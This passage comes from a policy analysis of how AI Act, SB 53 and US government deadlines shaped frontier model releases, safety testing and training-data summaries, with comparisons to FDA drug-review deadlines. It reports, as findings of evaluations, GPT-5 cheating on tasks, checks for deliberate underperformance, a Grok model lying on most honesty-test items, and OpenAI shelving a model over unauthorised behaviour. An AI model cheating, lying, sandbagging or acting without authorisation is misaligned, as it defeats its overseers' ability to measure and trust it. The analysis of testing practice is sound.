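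| Trial registration | Perhaps 6,300 entries for older trials | More than three times as many new entries a month, though many were late or vague | Journals could refuse each new paper |
| REACH | Files built largely from existing data | A continuing duty to register, and an unknown number of new tests | Companies needed registration to sell, and ECHA could demand missing data |

AI testing resembles Cash for Clunkers when a rule has a single important date. A developer that finishes a planned evaluation in July to meet an August deadline has no reason to repeat it on the same model in October. But any slump in testing after the deadline should be shorter than the slump in car sales, because a developer may release another model within months, while a car buyer may not need another car for years. The slump could last longer if the developer's testers are exhausted or have put off other work.

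The truck standard is the closest match for the EU AI Act's legacy clause, which gave models released before August 2025 two more years to comply. In both cases, acting early postpones or avoids the safety measure. But a truck manufacturer can build more of an existing product when orders rise, while an AI developer can only bring forward a model that is nearly ready. An exempt model is also likely to lose its users much sooner than an exempt truck wears out. Developers that would have to change the most to comply have the strongest incentive to release before the deadline, so the models that are rushed out may be the least tested.

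California's SB 53 works more like trial registration, because developers must report on each new frontier model and can do so partly by publishing tests they would have run anyway. A developer could write that it "assessed biological risks" without naming the test or the result, just as drug companies wrote "clinical response" in the trial registry. Journal editors at least required researchers to fill in a set list of fields, whereas SB 53 requires a summary of whatever assessments the developer made under its own plan.

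The EU's testing duties for the most capable models have more in common with REACH, because the regulator can demand evidence and restrict sales. But a chemical doesn't change, so a sound toxicity study from 1995 can still be valid in 2018, while a test of an AI model may be out of date after one more round of training. Developers will still be tempted to reuse results by arguing that a new model closely resembles one they have tested. ECHA's experience with read-across suggests that a regulator should ask for evidence of the resemblance before accepting those results.

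## What changed in AI releases and test reports when the rules took effect?

The clearest change so far is in what developers publish. For most of a year, OpenAI, Google and xAI did not publish the summaries of training data that EU law required for their new models. Two of OpenAI's summaries are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, days before the European Commission could start fining developers. Nobody has documented a similar increase in safety testing. Developers also did not visibly rush to release models before the EU's cutoff in August 2025.

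One response was relabelling, which means describing a model, an update or a document so that it falls outside a rule or under an easier one. Relabelling neither adds tests nor moves them earlier. Governments and companies also changed releases for reasons unrelated to any deadline.

| When | What happened | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI released major models just after the EU's cutoff for legacy models | No sign of pull-forward |
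| December 2025 | Anthropic published a second safety framework for SB 53 | Possibly relabelling; no known change in tests |
| February 2026 | OpenAI and Google argued that their own rules did not require certain safeguards or new reports | Relabelling, if their critics are right |
| June–July 2026 | The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of another | None of these |
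| July–August 2026 | Developers published overdue summaries of training data | More disclosure, part of it perhaps only earlier; no evidence about tests |
| September 2026 | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear |
| September–October 2026 | The US asked developers to keep new models from British testers, then reversed the request | None of these; one tester may have replaced another |

### Releases around 2 August 2025

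If developers had hurried to qualify for the AI Act's legacy clause, which gives models already on the market until August 2027 to comply, there should be a cluster of releases in July 2025 and a lull in August. These are some of the best-known releases from the two months:

| Date | Release | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Grok 4 | xAI |
| 11 July | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI |
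| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic |
| 5 August | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 21 August | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek |

Google probably had little to gain from the legacy clause when it released Deep Think, although releasing it the day before the cutoff looks suspicious. Google had announced Deep Think in May, and it was a slower reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on the market.

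The models released just after the cutoff are better evidence. Anthropic would have gained a two-year exemption for Opus 4.1 by releasing it four days earlier, and OpenAI would have gained the same for GPT-5 by releasing it six days earlier. GPT-5 may not have been ready by then. But if either company had valued the exemption highly, at least one of these models would probably have come out before the cutoff.

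Developers may have had little reason to hurry for the exemption, because the duties carried no fines for another year and they could put off complying without it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series after the cutoff with only brief descriptions of their training data, although all three had signed the EU's code of practice. The leading developers were also already publishing safety reports, so they may have expected the testing duties to add little work.

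Developers could also gain time by relabelling models. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, a European think tank, warned that developers might present later versions of old models as updates and so keep the longer deadline. Opus 4.1 could plausibly be presented this way, because Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally of the EU summaries, still listed Opus 4.1 as missing one in December 2026. Anthropic may have regarded it as an update to a legacy model, or may simply have been late. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also listed as missing a summary, even though it was a new family of models.

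In January 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether some newer models fell under the immediate duties, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. For at least one later model, OpenAI did not argue that the release was an update to an earlier model. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model."

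The rules could also have led developers to delay releases in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or the UK late.

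However, GovAI compared European release dates with American ones. If a company had moved a worldwide release from August to July, or postponed one everywhere, the gap between the two regions would still have been zero. The four companies also averaged only about four releases a month over the whole period, so a rush involving one or two models would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation between months.

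### Anthropic's two frameworks

Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's monitoring of AI companies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic could have relied on its existing Responsible Scaling Policy to meet the law's deadline for a published safety plan. Gallagher calls the new document "significantly thinner" because it defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them.

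The law clearly caused this document to exist, and by a certain date. There is no sign that it changed Anthropic's tests.

The split mattered by February 2026, when Anthropic released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. If only the compliance framework counts as Anthropic's plan under SB 53, the company did not have to justify dropping the promise under that law, and the attorney general could never have enforced the promise.

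Anthropic has said that its older policy remains voluntary and may go beyond what regulation requires. It has a reasonable case for keeping that policy separate from its legal plan, since a company that can be fined for breaking any promise has a reason to promise less. Before 2026 no American law penalised Anthropic for breaking either kind of commitment, so even a thin legal plan adds something enforceable. The public facts fit both this account and Gallagher's harsher one, that Anthropic tried to minimise its commitments under the law. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant because the plan is so easy to follow.

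SB 53 probably did not cause Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. But when a rule attaches a consequence the developer wants to avoid to a test result, the developer can run every test on time and still have a motive to read the results generously.

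### Disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3 Deep Think

In February 2026, with SB 53 in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, it acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

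OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Under OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguard applies only after a test has found long-range autonomy, so it may never apply if no good test exists. Developers would then have less reason to build one. The dispute could also have legal consequences, because SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own plan.

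Google's dispute was about whether old tests covered a new product. On 12 February it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

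A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. That would be relabelling, similar to a chemical company misusing read-across by applying one substance's test results to another that is too different. If Google's second reply is accurate, though, the company did test the new product before launch and only hadn't published the results. A seven-day delay would also be shorter than the three weeks Google took to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but two cases aren't enough to show that SB 53 made Google faster.

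Developers were already reading their own rules narrowly before SB 53 applied. The final version of xAI's framework, published in August 2025, barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied in 71.9% of cases on that test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A researcher who counted only the disputes of early 2026 might blame the law for a practice that began before it.

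In February, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it was too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements would affect risk management or actual harm. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) was still advising California on basic choices, such as how detailed developers' safety plans should be. It treats the law mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy, so the lack of measured results after one year isn't a sign that the law failed.

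### Interventions by the US government

US export controls kept two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, off the market from 12 June to 1 July 2026. According to GovAI, Fable had been widely available, while only selected organisations had access to Mythos. The British government sought an exemption, but Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that White House officials had signalled there was "zero chance" of one.

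Neither this withdrawal nor the limited release of GPT-5.6 fits any of the deadline categories. The government acted on particular models, one of them already in wide use, and Anthropic had no date to prepare for.

The two interventions complicate the study of other rules because they came just before EU fines became possible on 2 August. The number of models available to users fell in June and recovered in July, and a researcher who didn't know about the export controls might mistake the recovery for a rush to release models before the EU date. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 is also hard to study because users gained access in stages, so no single day separates the periods before and after release.

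The government also set itself a deadline for the voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the government met the deadline. This shows that officials completed a document, but because its terms are secret, we can't tell how many models they tested or whether developers had already run similar tests.

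In September the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) in City AM. An American official said the aim was to make sure the systems were secure before allies received them, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

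Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request already. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that the institute had not received the company's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that access was initially limited to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend it to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The request did not end all early British testing, however, because AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

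The effect on the number of tests depends on what each government would otherwise have done:

- If the US tested Mythos 5.1 only because of the new policy, and AISI lost its turn, one test replaced another and the total stayed the same.
- If the US would have tested the model anyway, the total fell by one.
- If AISI tested it later, the total stayed the same but the British results arrived later, perhaps after users already had the model.

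It seems more likely that some testing was lost than that US tests replaced British ones. The US government's testing centre was already assessing models regularly, so it would probably have examined Anthropic's new flagship even without a request to withhold the model from Britain. But if AISI gained access soon afterwards, its testing was only delayed.

A swap could also change the quality of the evidence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. AISI is also a government body, but it doesn't answer to the government that decides which American models may be exported. Tests by two different governments are better evidence than two tests by the same one if either government has a reason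 to want a particular result.

The Trump administration soon reversed the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, but sharing remained voluntary.

### What developers published before EU fines began

The EU's duty to publish a summary of training data offers an unusually good comparison because only the risk of a fine changed on 2 August 2026. The duty had already applied to new models for a year.

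During that year, few developers complied. Some months before the fines began, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* found that only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models. In March 2026 the leading developers had still published none. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among them. Open Future suggested that companies were delaying and waiting for a competitor to publish first.

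The first version of OpenAI's summary of training content for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the fines took effect and 97 days after OpenAI put the model on the EU market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed a day later, though the model had come out in December 2025. The AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries by 7 August and believed 20 more were missing.

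OpenAI finished the summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 within a day of each other, although they were due at different times. This timing is hard to explain without the threat of fines. The date a duty began seems to have mattered much less than the date when ignoring it could lead to a fine.

It is less certain whether the fines led to additional summaries or only earlier ones. If developers had only published their autumn summaries early, publication should have slumped after August, but the lab's tally had reached 80 by December. This suggests a lasting effect, although part of the increase could come from better searching, because the lab had complained that summaries were very hard to find. New models also kept creating new duties to publish summaries, which could explain some of the increase.

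The share of models with a summary did not improve. In August the lab had found 39 summaries and was still looking for 20, so it had found about 66%. In December it had found 80 and listed 46 as missing, so the share was about 63%. The 80 even include several that were not yet due, such as Microsoft's summaries for Phi-1, Phi-2 and Phi-3. Microsoft released these models in 2023 and 2024, so it had until August 2027 and published at least eight months early. If it would have met the later deadline anyway, these summaries were only moved earlier.

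The documents also contained little information. The lab mostly gave them a C for transparency and a C− to D for usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and gives only categories, such as "region-specific portals", for the websites OpenAI collected. Drug companies had responded similarly to the 2005 deadline for trial registration, filling in the field without giving the detail.

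Some of the missing summaries may involve relabelling. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the more prominent GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab points out that Sol might not need its own summary if OpenAI built it from Luna without significant changes, but could not tell whether this was why Sol had none.

None of this shows how the fines affected safety tests. A company can summarize its training data from existing records in days, while a serious evaluation may take weeks of work on a particular model. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission also started with formal requests for information, sending the first on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their testing and safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the Commission's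 approach before August as very cooperative.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked certain developers, among other things, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that some developers did not receive the request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

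These questions could lead a developer to invite more evaluators or act on their advice. The Commission would learn of the change from the developer's replies, but the public might not. Enforcement could therefore affect testing in its first months without the effect appearing in published reports.

### References to the AI Act on Hugging Face

The largest study of public reactions to the AI Act, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), covers Hugging Face, the biggest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its data come from the platform's public pages up to 2 September 2026, one month after fines became possible. The dataset includes more than 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications, about a million discussions, and more than 70 million notes that developers attached to changes in their files.

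The researchers searched all of this for the Act's name, abbreviation and official number. Two people independently sorted every match into categories and agreed on 96% of them. Most of the false matches came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. After removing the false matches and any text not in English, they had 1,394 descriptions, 41 discussions and 132 notes. Only about one description in 3,000 mentioned the Act.

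Of those 1,394 descriptions, 1,128 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two saying that the model complied or that users were responsible for their own compliance. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues observe that these statements mostly concern who is responsible and seldom explain how anyone complied. Only nine descriptions claimed that the Act did not apply. One owner mistakenly argued that a model was exempt because its training had used fewer than 10²³ operations, a figure from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act. Nine such claims on a platform of this size don't suggest that owners there often openly relabelled models to put them outside the rules.

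In one discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, announced that they had retired the models, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" in 2026. Withdrawing a model removes the need to document or test it. If many developers withdraw exempted models before the EU's legacy period ends in August 2027, the deadline will lead to fewer tests than the number of exempted models suggests.

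The study can't show whether the Act changed anyone's behaviour, because it took one snapshot and did not compare the months before and after a deadline. A developer can also comply without naming the Act, and most models on Hugging Face are too small to fall under the duty to test for systemic risk. The low count is consistent with widespread neglect of the Act, but also with the Act requiring very little of most people who use the platform.

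### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave its own standards as the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, though the timing makes it easy to credit the new laws. By then, SB 53 had been in force for almost nine months, the Commission had been able to impose fines for eight weeks, and the US government had just finished its testing framework.

The laws may have made no difference. OpenAI's researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, which could have harmed customers and lost the company business with or without these laws. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act sets a minimum score for alignment tests.

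The rules could still have influenced OpenAI's decision by making a release riskier. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to follow its own safety plan and summarise its risk assessments on the day of release. Publishing poor results would have been embarrassing, and hiding them could have been illegal. In Europe, the company risked a large fine. A series of security incidents at large AI companies that summer added to the pressure. They came only weeks before the Commission's first requests, according to Euractiv.

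OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February despite doubts about whether its safeguards met the company's own framework, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. SB 53 was in force both times, so it can't by itself explain the different decisions. EU fines, the summer's incidents and OpenAI's stricter requirements all came in between and may have contributed, but GPT-6.1 Astra may also just have had worse faults.

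OpenAI might have shelved the model even without these laws, which would make the case evidence of voluntary caution. But if legal risk was the deciding factor, the laws protected users from a model that would otherwise have reached them in October. The number of tests would be the same either way, because OpenAI had already run the tests that revealed the problem.

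## Do tests run against a deadline tell us less?

OpenAI was able to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests had revealed the model's faults in time. Testers in a hurry are more likely to miss such faults, so a deadline can increase the number of tests and still leave everyone less sure that a model is safe. The best evidence comes from American drug review, where drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems about three times as often as other drugs. Economists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dispute that finding. In AI, outside evaluators often get only about a week with a new model, mostly because of companies' release schedules rather than any law.

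### What testers lose when time is short

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Evaluators have to draw abilities out by rewriting instructions, supplying tools and repairing the software that lets the model act. In September 2024, METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview and twelve with the smaller o1-mini, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on either model's abilities. Small changes to the software kept improving the results, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

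Short windows also leave less time for repeat runs. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in one of every ten attempts. If evaluators make ten attempts, the chance that they never see it succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they make five, the chance is 59%. A team with time for 100 attempts could run ten tests of ten attempts each or twenty tests of five. The second plan covers more dangers, but when a model fails every attempt in a test, that is weaker evidence that it can't do the task.

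Odd results take time to investigate too. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and caught many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Evaluators who only had time to record the scores would have counted the cheating as success, and could not have told deliberate failure from inability. Haste can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that more time and access would reduce both kinds of error.

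Finally, the developer needs time to act on the results. METR had preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its release, and on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. That is long enough to postpone a launch or tighten a safeguard, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs, and patients and drug companies complained that it was too slow. A law passed that year made companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications on time. It had six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest, cut to ten in 1997. If it missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991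 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. They first reported such problems for 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

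The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch" too. He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, in the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines had a severe problem, compared with 5% of 226 others.

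Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with problems in the first group and 11 in the second. If the near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the rest, about four of them would have had problems. The finding therefore depends on roughly nine more drugs with problems than expected, which is why both sides argued over a handful of warnings.

Carpenter returned to the question with new coauthors and a larger dataset in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). They began by showing that the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, whereas before there were deadlines it had been lower in the sixth month. For other drugs, the peak in the approval rate moved from the twelfth month to the tenth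 when the deadline did.

They then looked at the safety of 337 drugs. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second figure is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines most harm the final stage of review, when reviewers settle the drug's label, including its warnings and the list of patients who should not take it. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that deadlines led the agency to "rush to finalize drug labels." A rushed label could make a useful drug more dangerous, even if the decision to approve it was right. The FDA also consulted its outside advisory committees on a smaller share of drugs once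 it had deadlines. It may have consulted them least often just before a deadline, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 study still contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and added those factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also written the FDA's published response to the 2008 study.

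In a later FDA study, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) examined more than 200 drugs submitted after November 1997 (*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*). How close a drug's approval came to the deadline did not predict later withdrawals or black box warnings, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. But only 11 of those drugs left the market for safety reasons and 30 received a warning, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It concludes that reviewers may be unable to foresee such problems from the data they currently receive. If that is right, giving reviewers another month with the same data would not help much.

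### Rushed reviews or harder cases?

If drugs approved near the deadline are less safe, the reason may be that they were harder to evaluate, rather than that reviewers rushed. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug quickly, while a difficult one takes all the time they have. Difficult drugs would then be more common near the deadline and would have more safety problems later. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* describes a study that fits this explanation. Drugs that the FDA approved in under 200 days were less likely to have safety problems later, and the researchers suggested that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety.

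Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs the FDA approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and reported that the result held. The second comparison is a better test, because difficult drugs took longer in the earlier period too. However, drugs and safety monitoring changed between the two periods.

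Year-end approvals give another way to separate the two explanations. December comes early in some reviews and late in others, so a December approval doesn't imply a long or difficult review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020; journal version 2021) covers approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Almost 19% came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. The FDA counts its yearly output to the end of September, so no official target explains the December rush. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before a break.

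Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The excess was larger in years when December's share of approvals was higher. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December drugs were harder to assess. They were no more chemically novel and had not spent longer under review. Companies don't seem to have timed risky applications for a busy month either, because drugs whose official deadline fell in December had no more adverse effects than others.

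These data also have weaknesses. Anyone can report an adverse effect without proving that the drug caused it, and popular drugs attract more reports. Adjusting for how widely Americans used each drug did not change the result. But with the strictest controls, the American estimate for December is only just statistically significant by the loosest conventional standard. The European estimate has stronger statistical support.

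Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushing drug approvals to meet deadlines causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. To reach the lower figure, they start with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse-effect reports per drug. A 20% increase in reports adds about 18,500, and about 7.6% of American reports involve a death. This calculation attributes all the additional reported deaths to hurried review, so it is better read as an illustration than a count. It also leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues say they can't tell whether faster review did more harm or good overall.

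Haste probably lowered the quality of some reviews, since difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the December pattern. The effect of haste near the FDA's official deadlines remains uncertain.

The FDA's deadline sets the longest time a review should take. Most AI rules set no such limit, because a developer that needs more time can release its model later. But an outside evaluator who must finish before a fixed launch date is in much the same position as an FDA reviewer in the tenth month. Officials with up to 30 days' access under the US voluntary framework may be too.

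### How long outside evaluators get

Developers rarely disclose how long outside evaluators had with a model. The table lists cases where the developer or the evaluators did, and gives the time in approximate working days.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11–15 |
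| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Under a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | 6 |

Most of these figures come from miclchen, who used an AI model to help compile quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports, and spot-checked them. Other sources support three of the rows. METR confirms that it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. Its report on GPT-5 gives four weeks between first access and release, which is consistent with three weeks of testing. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's documents for the Sonnet 4.5 figure. For later models, METR's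 *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* gives dates for the evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but not how long they took.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. None of the testing periods in the table is that long, though GPT-5's comes closest. METR first had access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before its release on 7 August, but shared preliminary results on 1 August, and it is unclear whether its access continued after that.

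A model can have a short outside evaluation and still have had substantial testing overall. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes "extensive safety evaluations" that the company ran before release, and developers' staff can start months before outsiders do. Short windows limit the chance for anyone independent to check that work.

A short testing window can end without a formal assessment, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, ahead of the release on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it concluded that it would need further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. That was probably more useful to readers than a hasty reassurance, but a count of organisations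 with early access would still include Apollo.

These windows don't show the effect of a legal deadline, because companies chose the release dates. No law required Anthropic to launch Opus 4.6 on 5 February, for example. The windows did not obviously lengthen after the EU's testing duties began in August 2025. They ranged from about 5 to 15 working days for models up to and including GPT-5, and from 3 to 10 for later models. But the evaluators and models differ, the sample is tiny, and all of these releases came before the EU could impose fines.

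### Would a minimum testing period help?

A minimum period would protect evaluators from competition between developers. Any company that cuts a week of testing can launch a week earlier, so each has a reason to cut testing even if all of them would prefer longer tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. A minimum would reduce that influence. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty tests and rerun them.

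GPT-5's evaluation provides some evidence that extra time helps. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than for earlier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. But OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident in its results, so the improvement wasn't all due to the extra time.

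Some problems would remain even with more testing time. METR thinks it may take much closer collaboration with a developer to assess convincingly whether a model might sabotage work inside that company. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, which limited METR's independence.

The most obvious drawback of longer testing is delay. If a developer stops changing a model while outsiders test it, extending the test from 5 working days to 20 postpones the release by three weeks. Customers wait longer for a better product, and a company bound by the rule may lose business to one that isn't. The developer's staff also have to support the evaluators for longer.

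The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem. A team that works 250 days a year and spends 5 days on each model can test 50 models. At 20 days each, it can test 12. Unless evaluators hire more people, a minimum testing time would give some models a thorough test and leave others with none. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly but warn against letting quality fall. A calendar deadline could make the shortage worse by sending many developers to the same few evaluators in the same month.

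Models also change during testing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A minimum testing period could encourage developers to hand over an early, weaker version so that the period starts sooner. Evaluators could divide the time, spending three weeks building and debugging their tests on a nearly finished version, then a week repeating the most important ones on the final model. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 covered two versions, though both within the same eight days.

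The length could also depend on how new the model is. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for minor updates and deeper access for models with large jumps in ability. That would save evaluators' time for the releases that need it most, but it would also give developers a reason to describe a major model as a minor update. Google's critics say the company did this with Gemini 3 Deep Think. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to classify each model.

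Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy for drugs: a second review in January of those approved in a year-end rush, before they go on sale. An AI developer could similarly release a hastily tested model to a small group of customers first, and widen access only after evaluators had finished. This would give evaluators the time they need without stopping the launch altogether, though the first customers would bear more of the risk.

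## What records would be needed to measure the effect?

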